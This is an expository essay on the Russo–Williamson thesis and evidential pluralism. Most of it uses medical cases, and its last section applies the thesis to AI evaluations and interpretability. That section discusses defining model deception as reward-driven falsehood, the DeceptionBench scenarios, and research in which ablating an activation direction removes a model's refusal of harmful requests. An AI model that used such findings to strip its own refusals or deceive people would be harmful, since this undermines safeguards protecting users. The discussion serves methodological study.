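# Evidential pluralism and the Russo–Williamson thesis in AI evaluation and interpretability

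## What the Russo–Williamson thesis says and why

The Russo–Williamson thesis says that to establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish both that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism links A to B. It is named after the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that medical researchers base their causal claims on evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism together. Williamson and others have since developed the thesis into a theory of causal enquiry called evidential pluralism, first for medicine and later for policy and law.

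The rule conflicts with the usual rankings in evidence-based medicine, the movement that taught doctors to grade evidence explicitly. These rankings put clinical trials at the top and knowledge of mechanisms at or near the bottom. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, reproduces one ranking, from a training course, that places animal and test-tube research below opinions. If the thesis is right, doctors who follow such a ranking discard evidence that is usually needed to establish causal claims.

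The same question arises for AI models, since people want to know what makes a model behave as it does. A behavioural evaluation tests an AI model by looking only at what it outputs or does. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. It is not obvious whether either alone is enough to support a claim about causes. Russo and Williamson had medicine in mind, though, and their argument is easiest to follow there.

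### The argument for needing both

Correlation has a stricter meaning here than in everyday talk. A and B are correlated if they remain probabilistically dependent after accounting for B's other known causes, C. Formally, P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C), so among people with the same C, learning whether A is present still changes the probability of B.

*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013), which Russo and Williamson co-wrote, argues that causal claims need evidence of correlation because people use them for prediction and control, among other things. If B is just as likely with A as without it, knowing about A does not help predict B, and changing A does not change B. Knowing a mechanism is not enough, because a mechanism can exist and still have no net effect. The contraceptive pill, for example, promotes blood clots through its hormones, but it also prevents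 pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. Someone could understand both pathways very well and still not know which effect is larger. To find out, researchers have to count clots in women who take the pill and women who do not.

A mechanism is the arrangement of parts and activities through which a cause produces its effect, such as the chambers, valves and contractions by which a heart pumps blood. The argument for requiring one starts from the fact that correlation is not causation. Williamson lists thirteen possible explanations of an observed correlation between A and B, only one of which is that A causes B. For example, bread prices in Britain correlate with sea levels in Venice because both have been rising, for unrelated reasons, and cases of consumption correlate with cases of scrofula because both words refer to tuberculosis. People don't infer causation in these cases because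 they have background knowledge about how the things in question work, and more data of the same kind would not change their conclusion.

The explanation that worries researchers most is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlate when neither causes the other. The standard remedy is a randomised trial. If chance decides who receives a treatment, the treatment should not correlate with any hidden cause of recovery. But chance can also distribute those causes unevenly between the groups, especially in a small trial. Clarke and colleagues give the extreme example of a randomised trial that found a correlation between patients' length of stay in hospital and prayers said for them retroactively. Hardly anyone concludes that the prayers worked, because given what we know about the world, a fluke is far more plausible than any mechanism by which they could have.

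A more ordinary case comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which evaluates suspected carcinogens. As Williamson recounts, the largest study of mobile phones found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, also found one. The agency judged the evidence of a mechanism to be weak, so it considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. It concluded that causation was neither established nor ruled out.

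Mechanisms also matter for generalising beyond the sample. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu succeeded, but a very similar one in Bangladesh largely failed. Clarke and colleagues follow the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in attributing the failure to planners overlooking differences in social structure. The programme worked by changing what mothers did, which helps little where mothers do not control the family's food. Planners could not have learned this from a correlation measured in Tamil Nadu, however carefully it was measured.

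### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study comparing the smoking habits of patients with and without lung cancer. They concluded that smoking was an important cause of the disease. Doll later recalled defending that conclusion against Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the day, in a debate organised by medical students at Cambridge.

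Fisher accepted the correlation but offered two other explanations of it. The early stages of cancer, with their chronic inflammation, might lead people to smoke, or a common cause might lie behind both. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, his 1958 letter to *Nature*, suggests genotype as the common cause. Some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a susceptibility to lung cancer, in which case the correlation would be real but giving up smoking would not prevent the disease. In a further letter, Fisher added that people take up cigarettes, pipes or cigars partly because of temperament, so one should not assume that the groups are genetically alike. Genetic differences between the groups would explain some oddities in the data, such as why pipes and cigars, despite their stronger fumes, were associated with less cancer than cigarettes.

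This was logically sound. Doll and Hill could match patients by age and sex, but not by their version of a gene that nobody had identified, and no one was going to randomise people to decades of smoking.

One reply, from Jerome Cornfield, was statistical. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and the gene explains the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Then smokers' cancer rate divided by non-smokers' cancer rate can be at most p₁/p₀. (The two ratios are equal if only carriers ever get lung cancer, which is the best case for Fisher. Any cancer among non-carriers pulls the ratio of cancer rates closer to one.) So if smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. According to Kinesis Magazine's *Does Smoking Really Cause Cancer?* (2021),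 the computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that Cornfield had in effect demonstrated the causal link. That is a serious rival reading of the episode, but the inequality shows only how strong a confounder would have to be. To conclude that no such gene exists, one must also judge it implausible that a gene could influence smoking that strongly, which is arguably already a judgement about mechanisms.

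The other reply was evidence of how smoke might cause cancer. In the 1950s researchers painted cigarette tar on the skin of mice and produced tumours, and pathologists found abnormal cells in the airways of dead smokers. The US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964. Fisher, who died in 1962, never engaged with much of this evidence. Paul Stolley, whose critique appears in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), complains that Fisher knew little about case-control studies, got the population data wrong and made no apparent attempt to weigh the evidence as a whole.

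As Wilde (2021), in *Evidential Pluralism in Medicine*, reports, Russo and Williamson hold that smoking was not an established cause until researchers had evaluated both kinds of study. On that reading the case supports the mechanism half of the thesis: the correlation came first, it was strong, and a common cause remained a live possibility. (Alex Broadbent, among others, thinks the association studies were sufficient without any help.)

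The thesis requires one to establish that a suitable mechanism exists, but Williamson is explicit that it does not require a detailed account of that mechanism. The details are one of several ways to establish that it exists. Gerd Pfeifer and Mikhail Denissenko did not show until the 1990s that a product of benzo(a)pyrene, a substance in tar, damages p53, a gene that protects against tumours. If the thesis required this level of detail, it would absurdly imply that smoking was not an established cause of cancer until three decades after the Surgeon General's report.

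### Other cases from medicine

The cholera case follows the same order. In 1892 an epidemic struck Hamburg but nearly spared Altona, the next city down the Elbe, even though Altona drew its water from below Hamburg's sewage outlets. Altona, unlike Hamburg, passed its water through slow sand filters. According to Clarke and colleagues, this correlation did not persuade Robert Koch's opponents that filtration prevented cholera. Koch then proposed that the sand removed the cholera bacterium, and his view prevailed after bacterial counts before and after filtration supported it. This case also supports the mechanism half of the thesis.

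Puerperal fever, an infection that killed many women after childbirth, is another example, though a more awkward one. In Vienna in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far more women died on the ward where medical students delivered babies after dissecting corpses than on the ward that midwives ran. He made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths fell steeply. Most doctors were unconvinced until germ theory supplied a mechanism decades later. This shows that doctors demanded a mechanism, but not that they were right to, and many readers will feel that the fall in deaths should have been enough. Williamson intends the thesis both as a description of how medicine has established causes and as an account of how it should, and the history bears much more directly on the description.

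Evidence of mechanism and evidence of difference-making both helped show that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found it in the stomachs of ulcer patients in the early 1980s. Sceptics replied that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, or that these ones had merely settled in tissue that was already damaged. Researchers answered the first objection by discovering that the bacterium makes an enzyme that neutralises the acid around it. Trials answered the second by showing that ulcers mostly did not return after antibiotics cleared the infection, which meant the bacterium made a difference to the disease.

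Anthrax, which Clarke and colleagues add to the list, is the best example for the correlation half of the thesis on its own. By the late 1870s, Koch and Louis Pasteur had worked out a good deal about how the anthrax bacillus causes disease, including how its spores survive in soil. Full acceptance of the causal claim came only after a public trial in 1881. Pasteur's team vaccinated 25 sheep, left 25 unvaccinated, and injected all 50 with the bacillus. All the unvaccinated sheep died. Of the vaccinated sheep, 24 stayed healthy and one died of complications of pregnancy. The trial varied vaccination and not exposure to the bacillus, so it gives only indirect support to the claim that the bacillus causes anthrax, through a vaccine whose design presupposed that claim.

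### A thesis about evidence, with an optional theory of causation

The thesis is about how we establish causal relationships and does not define causation. EBM+, a programme that applies the thesis to medical evidence, also treats it as an answer to that question rather than to the question of what causality is. Similarly, we may need to detect both smoke and heat to be sure of a fire without thinking that a fire consists of smoke and heat.

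Russo and Williamson also have a theory of causation, which they call epistemic. They argue that if causation were only difference-making, evidence of mechanisms would be redundant once a correlation was secure, and that if it were only mechanisms, evidence of correlation would be redundant once a mechanism was secure. Since medicine needs both kinds of evidence, they conclude that causation is neither. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, propose instead that our causal claims are a kind of map of the inferences we may draw when we predict, explain and intervene. This does not make causation a matter of opinion, because some maps are better than others. One can accept the thesis about evidence without accepting this theory. Shan and Williamson (2023), in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, leave the nature of causation open, and Wilde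 (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, interprets that neutrality as a deliberate strategy to put off as few people as possible.

### The current formulation

Shan and Williamson split evidential pluralism into two claims, and *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) keeps this division. Object pluralism is the claim that establishing causation normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism. The mechanism must be able to account for the size of the correlation, after allowing for any counteracting mechanisms. Study pluralism is the claim that, to assess causation, one should normally examine both association studies and mechanistic studies where available. An association study compares how often the effect occurs with and without the putative cause. A mechanistic study tests for features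 of the mechanism thought to link the two.

Shan and Williamson count a claim as established only if the evidence justifies confidence both that it is true and that further evidence will not overturn it. People can sensibly act on weaker evidence, for instance by taking an easy precaution against a danger that nobody has established.

The thesis includes the word "normally" because of some unusual cases. An unstable atom may reach its ground state through either of two intermediate states. Passing through the first causes it to arrive, but it would have arrived through the second anyway, so the probability of arrival is the same and there is no correlation. Absences are a problem for the mechanism requirement. Failing to treat a patient can cause a blood clot, but no physical process connects the missing treatment to the clot. Shan and Williamson set these cases aside because they consider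 them rarely a problem in practice.

The distinction between objects and studies goes back to a criticism by Illari (2011). In *Mechanistic evidence*, she pointed out that "mechanistic evidence" can mean either evidence of a mechanism, however obtained, or evidence from a particular kind of method, such as laboratory work. She concluded that the thesis is true on some readings and false on others, and that only two weaker versions are worth supporting. Defenders now require evidence of both objects, but it need not come from two kinds of study.

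Even if every cause works through some mechanism, researchers need not always look for the mechanism separately, because one good study may provide evidence of both the correlation and the mechanism. A large, well-run randomised trial can make confounding and chance so implausible that a mechanism is the best remaining explanation of its result, though Clarke and colleagues think few real trials are that good. Evidence of a mechanism can also be evidence of a correlation. Laboratory tests of how a parachute slows a falling body are evidence that parachute use and survival are correlated, and together with casual observation they establish that parachutes save lives, without a randomised trial.

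Shan and Williamson define association studies and mechanistic studies by the role a study plays for a particular causal claim, so a study's kind can change with the claim. A survey that compares DNA damage in the lungs of smokers and non-smokers is an association study for the claim that smoking damages DNA. It is a mechanistic study for the claim that smoking causes cancer, because DNA damage is a step between smoking and cancer.

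## How evidence of correlation and mechanism is weighed, and the objections

Williamson draws the procedure as a diagram, which Shan and Williamson explain at length. The claim that A causes B is at the top. Below it are the two claims needed to support it, that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism links them. The studies are at the bottom, with arrows running up from each kind of study to the claims it bears on.

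Association studies bear most directly on the correlation. They have to allow only for potential confounders, which are those that current knowledge gives reason to suspect, so even a well-established correlation may still be due to a common cause that nobody has thought of. Williamson (2025) explains in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* that a randomised trial makes this less likely, so it can also be indirect evidence of a mechanism.

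Mechanistic studies work indirectly, by testing specific hypotheses about how a cause produces its effect. If the claim is that watching violent television makes people violent, researchers might test whether viewers identify with aggressive characters and become more aggressive themselves. A positive result supports that hypothesis, which in turn supports the general claim that some adequate mechanism exists. Specific hypotheses can also affect the correlation claim. A well-understood mechanism can make a correlation more credible, as with parachutes, while a hypothesis about how people become violent might point to a confounder that the association studies overlooked.

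A correlation between A and B, together with one pathway from A to B, does not establish that A causes B. Shan and Williamson discuss an objection from the philosopher Julian Reiss, who imagines that violent television makes some viewers more aggressive but deters others, and that the two effects cancel out exactly. Viewing and violence are still correlated, but only because both depend on socio-economic status. Researchers would then find a correlation and a mechanism even though viewing has no net effect on violence. Shan and Williamson reply that socio-economic status is an obvious potential confounder, so the correlation would disappear once researchers controlled for it. They add that researchers have to consider the whole "mechanism complex", which consists of the pathway by which A produces B and anything that counteracts, reinforces or enables it. This answers Reiss's example, because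 the confounder and the counteracting pathway are both easy to think of, but researchers could still miss subtler ones.

Requiring the mechanism to account for the size of the correlation guards against a similar mistake. If the known pathway could produce only a tenth of the correlation, something else, such as confounding, must be producing the rest, and may well be producing the whole correlation.

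### When a claim counts as established

A claim counts as established only if the evidence justifies high confidence both that it is true and that it will survive further research. Jones and colleagues contrast this with orthodox evaluation, in which, they say, a treatment counts as effective if the confidence interval for its average effect excludes zero, even when the next study could plausibly change the estimate substantially. This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because GRADE, a very widely used system for rating medical evidence, for years described high-quality evidence as evidence that further research was very unlikely to change.

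Still, the second condition matters, and Williamson connects it to the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings are not reproduced when other researchers repeat the study. He suggests that failed replications do so much damage because scientists have already treated the original associations as established causes. If they had waited for evidence of a mechanism, a failed replication would more often be an ordinary event. This is plausible, but he does not claim that anyone has tested it.

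A claim can meet both conditions and still be false, since evidence can be systematically misleading. Shan and Williamson nevertheless allow an established claim to serve as evidence for others, which Wilde points out will put off philosophers who think that only truths can be evidence. He also thinks those philosophers could accept evidential pluralism with a stricter standard for establishing claims, so the dispute leaves the procedure mostly unchanged.

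Six grades rank below "established": provisionally established, arguably true, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out and ruled out. The grade depends on both the quality of the evidence and the confidence it justifies. Moderate-quality evidence can make a claim provisionally established at best, even if it clearly supports the claim.

Reviewers grade the correlation claim and the general mechanism claim, and the causal claim receives the lower of the two grades. If the correlation is provisionally established but the mechanism is arguably false, the claim that A causes B is graded arguably false. Reviewers can skip the mechanistic studies if the association studies rule out a correlation, or if those studies are good enough to establish causation by themselves and no proposed mechanism casts doubt on the result.

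### A worked example: face-mask mandates

Alexandra Trofimov and Williamson tried the procedure on the disputed question of whether legal requirements to wear masks in public during the Covid-19 pandemic reduced symptomatic infections, hospitalisations and deaths. Jones and colleagues, including Trofimov and Williamson, describe the review.

The association studies included one of all 50 US states, one of 188 countries, and a natural experiment that compared the timing of mandates in 15 states and Washington DC. In each, mandates were associated with fewer infections or slower growth in infections. The studies controlled for several confounders, though two did not control for enforcement or compliance. Trofimov and Williamson judged the correlation established because it held across varied places, but they thought enough risk of confounding remained to make the mechanism worth examining.

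The proposed mechanism was that mandates make more people wear masks, and masks reduce transmission. Evidence for the first step came from surveys in five cities and from an observational study of about 110,000 people in the United States, which found three times as much mask-wearing under local mandates. The surveys relied on people's own reports, while the observational study was open to confounding, so the same error was unlikely to explain both results. But the evidence came from only a few countries, so the reviewers graded the first step provisionally established.

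The evidence that masks reduce transmission was more mixed. An influential review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that masks made little or no difference. Trofimov and Williamson treated it as inconclusive because most of its trials took place before the pandemic and tested whether masks protect the wearer rather than other people. Only one trial had a low risk of bias in every respect. Another review, which added 71 observational studies to four trials, found that masks do reduce transmission, but by its own assessment the studies were at high risk of bias. Trofimov and Williamson also had a comparison of 196 countries and a laboratory experiment showing that the virus can stay infectious in the air for hours, and they graded this step as established.

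A chain of steps can be no better established than its weakest step, so the reviewers rated the mechanism hypothesis as a whole "provisionally established". However, the association studies were so strong that the reviewers upgraded the general claim, that some adequate mechanism exists, to "established". Since they now considered both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism established, they rated the causal claim established too.

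The conclusion may well be right, but a sceptic could dispute how the reviewers reached it. They discounted a null result from trials because of the risk of bias, then relied partly on observational studies that also had serious problems. They also used the association studies to strengthen the mechanism claim and the mechanistic studies to strengthen the correlation claim. One study can legitimately bear on both claims, but this approach makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Jones and colleagues present the review as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it lacked a systematic search and formal tools for assessing bias. A fuller review is under way.

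### Objections to requiring both a correlation and a mechanism

Object pluralism, the claim that establishing causation requires both a correlation and a mechanism, is the stronger half of the theory. Someone could reject it and still accept study pluralism, which only requires reviewers to examine both kinds of study.

Broadbent (2011) objects to the stronger claim. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, he calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" of causal inference. One of his cases is John Snow, who went from door to door in London and gathered strong evidence that cholera spread through the water supply. Many doctors resisted, partly because he had no mechanism they found plausible, while they did have one for the rival theory that bad air spread disease. Broadbent argues that demanding a mechanism favours whatever people already believe, and that in the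 cases of Snow and Semmelweis people died as a result. He says that if germ theory had never arrived, Russo and Williamson would have to say that we could still rationally dismiss Semmelweis, however much evidence for disinfecting hands had accumulated.

He also gives the more everyday example of raki, a clear Turkish spirit that goes cloudy when someone adds water. Turks knew for centuries that the water caused this, before anyone could explain how.

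The reply is that researchers have to establish that a mechanism exists but don't have to identify it. People who drink raki can add water whenever they like and see the drink turn cloudy every time. This makes coincidence or a common cause unlikely, so they have good evidence that some mechanism is responsible. Broadbent himself accepts much of this. He interprets general causal claims in epidemiology as claims that some mechanism exists, and observes that we can know something exists without knowing what it is. The reply succeeds as a defence of the current theory.

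But if repeated interventions can establish that a mechanism exists, then Semmelweis's figures might have been enough, and his colleagues' demand for a mechanism is no longer an example of good practice. Dammann (2020), in *Etiological Explanations*, objects that Russo and Williamson answered Broadbent by moving from the claim that both kinds of evidence are necessary to the claim that they deserve equal treatment, and concludes that Broadbent's point stands. I think he is right about the 2007 version of the thesis, at least if it requires separate evidence of a mechanism, but not about the version that Shan and Williamson defend.

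The economist and philosopher François Claveau objects to the other requirement, correlation. According to Shan and Williamson, he argues that economists established that stricter conditions for unemployment benefit reduce unemployment, even though nobody had a measure of strictness comparable across countries. They relied on evidence about how the conditions work. Shan and Williamson reply that studies in the Netherlands and Switzerland found correlations between particular sanctions or warnings and people leaving benefits for work. Where there is no such evidence, they say, economists may not have established the claim. The Dutch and Swiss studies are a good answer to Claveau, but the further suggestion is weaker because a defender of the thesis could say the same about any counterexample.

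Dammann worries instead that the thesis is true but trivial. In his view, a cause can make a difference only through a mechanism, and researchers can learn about a mechanism only by observing differences among its parts. Evidence of difference-making is therefore always evidence of a mechanism, and vice versa. He adds that Russo and Williamson show only that medical researchers use both kinds of evidence, not that they need both.

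The triviality objection depends on confusing differences inside a mechanism with the overall difference A makes to B. With the contraceptive pill, researchers could have excellent evidence for every step of both pathways without knowing the net effect on clots. They can therefore have one kind of evidence without the other, even if causes and mechanisms always occur together. Dammann's point about use and need is correct, but the case for needing both kinds of evidence also rests on the many non-causal explanations of a correlation, and he does not show that this argument fails.

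One version of his worry is harder to answer. If researchers have ruled out chance, bias, confounding and every other non-causal explanation of a correlation, they have also shown that some mechanism exists, even if they never considered mechanisms. The only exceptions are the unusual cases that the word "normally" sets aside. The more freely defenders allow association studies to establish mechanisms, the less object pluralism adds to what careful researchers already do. Evidential pluralism then affects practice mostly through study pluralism, according to which reviewers should look at evidence that they might otherwise ignore.

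### Objections to relying on mechanistic studies

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, doubts that evidence of mechanism is good enough. Doctors have often reasoned from mechanisms to treatments or advice that turned out useless or harmful, such as bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. Antiarrhythmic drugs are his best-known example. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In a large trial, however, patients who took the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

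Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that such failures have general causes. People's understanding of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and what they learn in a laboratory may not hold outside it. Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically, as when a drug has the opposite of its expected effect. Finally, researchers face the "extrapolator's circle", in which they may need to know so much about a new population to establish that a mechanism works the same way there that they no longer need to extrapolate.

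Shan and Williamson's reply to the antiarrhythmic case is convincing. Nobody had established that the drugs were correlated with survival, so evidential pluralism would not have counted them as effective. The case illustrates why a mechanism is not enough. Shan and Williamson also largely agree with Howick about trials. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, says that reasoning from mechanisms is unnecessary when there are high-quality controlled studies, and Shan and Williamson agree that such studies can sometimes be sufficient. Howick also accepts that mechanistic reasoning has a role where its problems can be overcome.

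Jones and colleagues add that mechanistic studies should not be ranked below trials as if they were a single, inferior method. A randomised trial can itself be a mechanistic study if it measures an intermediate step. Reviewers can assess each study for bias according to its design, although they may first need to develop tools for some designs, such as simulations of interacting individuals. This reply also succeeds, but it shows only that mechanistic studies can be good, not that the available ones usually are.

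The problem of extrapolation is harder to resolve. When the question is whether A causes B in the people studied, defenders can say that it is enough for some mechanism to exist. But by their own account, applying the result to other people requires knowing whether the important details of the mechanism are the same in them, so incomplete knowledge of the mechanism is a serious obstacle.

Other critics worry mainly about the people who interpret the evidence. Andreoletti and Teira, in *Rules Versus Standards* (2019), compare drug regulation based on rules with regulation based on broader standards. Under a rule, a regulator might approve a drug after two positive trials. Under a standard, the regulator decides whether the evidence as a whole establishes that the drug works, which leaves more to judgement and gives companies more to argue about. They conclude that pluralist regulation would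 cost much more than the present system. Bennett Holman similarly objects that evidential pluralism describes medicine as though no one had a financial interest in the answer. Howick thinks it would suit drug companies, since it could help them get approval without evidence that patients benefit.

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how this might happen. Its manufacturer, Biogen, had run two large trials with conflicting results. According to the trade publication BioCentury, ten members of an expert committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted against treating the more favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. Officials raised the possibility of accelerated approval only after that vote. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably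 likely to help patients. Biogen later abandoned the drug. *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Sung and Holman, 2023) uses the case to question the role of mechanistic evidence in such decisions.

Evidential pluralism does not support the claim that aducanumab worked. The trials gave conflicting results on whether patients who took it declined more slowly, so the correlation was not established, and strong evidence about plaques could not make up for that. But this does not fully answer the critics, who worry about what happens when regulators give mechanistic evidence more weight and a company has a great deal of money at stake. Jones and colleagues suggest that mechanistic studies may be less exposed to commercial pressure because industry funds fewer of them. That is little help here, since the evidence about plaques came from Biogen's own trials.

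The pluralists' better reply is that judgement can be structured. At the International Agency for Research on Cancer, separate groups of experts grade the evidence from human, animal and mechanistic studies, and a fixed table guides how the grades combine. For example, a substance is placed in the highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", if the evidence is limited in humans, sufficient in animals and strong on mechanism. The agency also publishes the experts' interests in advance and admits observers from industry and the public. Evidential pluralism can therefore use rules, but experts still have to decide what counts as "limited" or "strong", and a regulator that convened a similar panel for every drug would face the costs that Andreoletti and Teira describe.

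These objections about bias and cost apply mainly to study pluralism, and they are partly empirical. A broader evidence base gives reviewers more chances to notice an error, but also more material to choose from when they want a particular answer. Jones and colleagues think evidential pluralism is probably more reliable than orthodox evaluation, but say this still has to be shown across a range of cases. In *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world* (2024), Landes and Auker-Howlett could check the existing system against evidence of its performance, but had to assess its rivals by reasoning alone. Past cases are of limited use because their outcomes are already known. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Against Evidentiary Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman therefore recommend that philosophers take positions on drugs whose outcomes are not yet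 known.

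## What counts as correlation and as mechanism in an AI model

Few works apply the Russo–Williamson thesis to AI by name. Williamson's *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI* (2021) is a two-page note in the periodical *The Reasoner*. In 2024 the University of Kent's page on applications of evidential pluralism had no heading for AI. A much longer treatment comes from the construction industry.

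Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose designing software whose advice to site managers, for example about the risk of delays, rests on both association studies and mechanistic studies. To predict delays in tunnelling, designers would search past project records for correlations between late designs and late completion. They would also interview people about how a late design approval holds up procurement and then the schedule. This applies the thesis straightforwardly, but to causal claims about building sites rather than about the AI model.

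Love and colleagues also sort methods of explaining a model's outputs by the evidence they provide. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and Love and colleagues class their results as evidence of association. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, which they call a "quasi-mechanistic" insight. In one hypothetical example, a program estimates a 72% risk of a serious incident. The estimate would drop to 28% if the site cut its share of inexperienced workers from 40% to below 20% and inspected scaffolding twice a week instead of once.

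That label is doubtful. A counterfactual explanation compares the outputs for two inputs without examining what happens in between. This makes it an association study, though an experimental one, for the claim that an input causes an output. LIME and SHAP also alter inputs and record what happens to the output, so they belong in the same group. None of the three is direct evidence that inexperienced workers cause accidents, because they describe the model and not the site. Love and colleagues give an example of this gap, in which programs that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. Someone could have correctly explained what caused those programs' outputs without learning anything about Covid-19.

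### Which causal claims are at issue

The thesis applies directly to causal claims about AI models, for example, that a user's stated opinion causes a model to agree, that an internal component causes a behaviour, or that a change in training causes a trait.

People also say that a model has a capability or a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive. Such a claim does not look causal, and it may mean only that the model does something at a certain rate, in which case counting is enough. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like failures in AI models, calls this behavioural evidence, meaning that the behaviour occurs at rate p in a given set-up with a given way of scoring. This is not a claim about causes, so the thesis does not apply to it.

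People usually mean more than that. Someone who calls a model deceptive expects something about the model to make it mislead people in untested situations. Gupta and colleagues suggest, as one possible definition, that a model deceives when it makes false statements that increase its reward while it has access to the correct information. On this definition, calling a model deceptive means claiming that a reward for misleading someone causes it to state falsehoods. A is the reward, B is the false statement, and C includes the other known causes of false statements, such as ignorance, confusion and instructions to play a part. Similarly, "the model can solve problems of this kind" means that the structure of a problem causes the model to answer correctly, which would be false if it had merely memorised the answers in training.

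Restating a disposition in this way makes it easier to see when a test measures the wrong thing. DeceptionBench is a set of 150 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. One prompt asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation, without mentioning that the donation never took place. A model that produces the certificate cannot know it is helping with a fraud, but the scoring instructions include the missing fact and treat refusal as the right answer. DeceptionBench's reported 97.1% agreement with human raters evidently did not prevent this problem.

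"Deception" also implies something about mechanism. A model might produce the same false statement because its instructions were ambiguous, because it was playing a role, because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because it had a goal of its own. Someone who attributes the statement to such a goal is asserting a particular mechanism, which is more than the thesis requires.

### Probes and internal interventions

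A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next, until the last layer produces the output. Researchers can study the activations with probes and internal interventions.

To build a probe for refusal, researchers run a model on a set of prompts, record its activations at one layer, and note which prompts it refuses. They then train a small classifier to predict refusal from the activations alone and test it on new prompts. If it predicts well, then p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where h is the activations and y is refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability findings should be stated in causal terms. They say this result shows that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information.

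Evidential pluralism requires a correlation to remain after accounting for the effect's other known causes, so a probe's accuracy alone does not establish one. For instance, an earlier layer might respond to violent words and separately influence both the activations at the probed layer and the refusal. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the refused and accepted prompts for topic, length and tone.

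In an internal intervention, researchers run the model normally, then run it again, overwrite the activations at one place, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the outputs. They might set the activations to zero (ablation), copy them from a run on another prompt (patching), or add a vector to them (steering). They are now comparing p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that they set the activations to the value h̃ instead of observing the value that occurred. Because they chose the value, a common cause in an earlier layer cannot explain the change in refusal.

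Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal as a good example. Arditi's team found a direction in the activations of several models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general tests stayed close to normal. The test scores matter because enough damage to a model will change almost any behaviour.

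People often conclude too much from results like this. According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention establishes the average effect of a particular edit on the prompts tested, but not that the edited component is the only mechanism for refusal or that the edit will work against new attacks. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour without showing that it is necessary. When a particular jailbreak prompt has produced a harmful answer, researchers may also ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the parts of the model depend on each other.

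In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the method supported, for example because of the verb "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit". This figure depends on how literally one takes such words, and Joshi and colleagues accept that some may be conventions of the field.

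### Why "behavioural or internal" is a different question

Illari pointed out that, in medicine, what a piece of evidence is about is separate from the method that produced it. The same distinction applies to AI, so behavioural evaluations are not necessarily association studies, and interpretability studies are not necessarily mechanistic studies. Williamson similarly notes that some mechanistic studies use statistical methods, while others, such as qualitative studies, do not.

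A probe examines the inside of a model but measures only how two things vary together, so it can contribute only evidence of correlation to the claim that an internal feature causes refusal. An experiment that uses only prompts can provide evidence of a mechanism without looking inside the model. Suppose a model endorses a wrong answer more often when the user has endorsed it first. The model might be favouring the user's opinion, or it might be repeating whatever answer appears in the prompt. Researchers could test this by attributing the wrong answer to a stranger with whom the user disagrees. If the model still endorses it, repetition is the better explanation.

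Whether a study counts as evidence about correlation or about mechanism also depends on the claim, as it did with the survey of DNA damage in smokers. Suppose a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations while the model is stating a false one. This is at most evidence about a correlation if the claim is that those activations cause the model's answers. But it is mechanistic evidence if the claim is that a reward causes the model to lie, because having the correct information is one of the steps in lying.

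Typical studies for each kind of claim would be:

| Causal claim | Evidence of correlation | Evidence of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the prompt causes an output | Outputs with and without the feature, with the rest of the prompt unchanged | Prompts that separate rival explanations; interventions on the steps in between |
| An internal component causes a behaviour | Probes on matched prompts; behaviour with and without the component | Tests of what activates the component and what later layers do with its output |
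| A change in training causes a trait | How often the trait appears after this training and after comparable training | Tests for an internal change, and for whether undoing it removes the trait |
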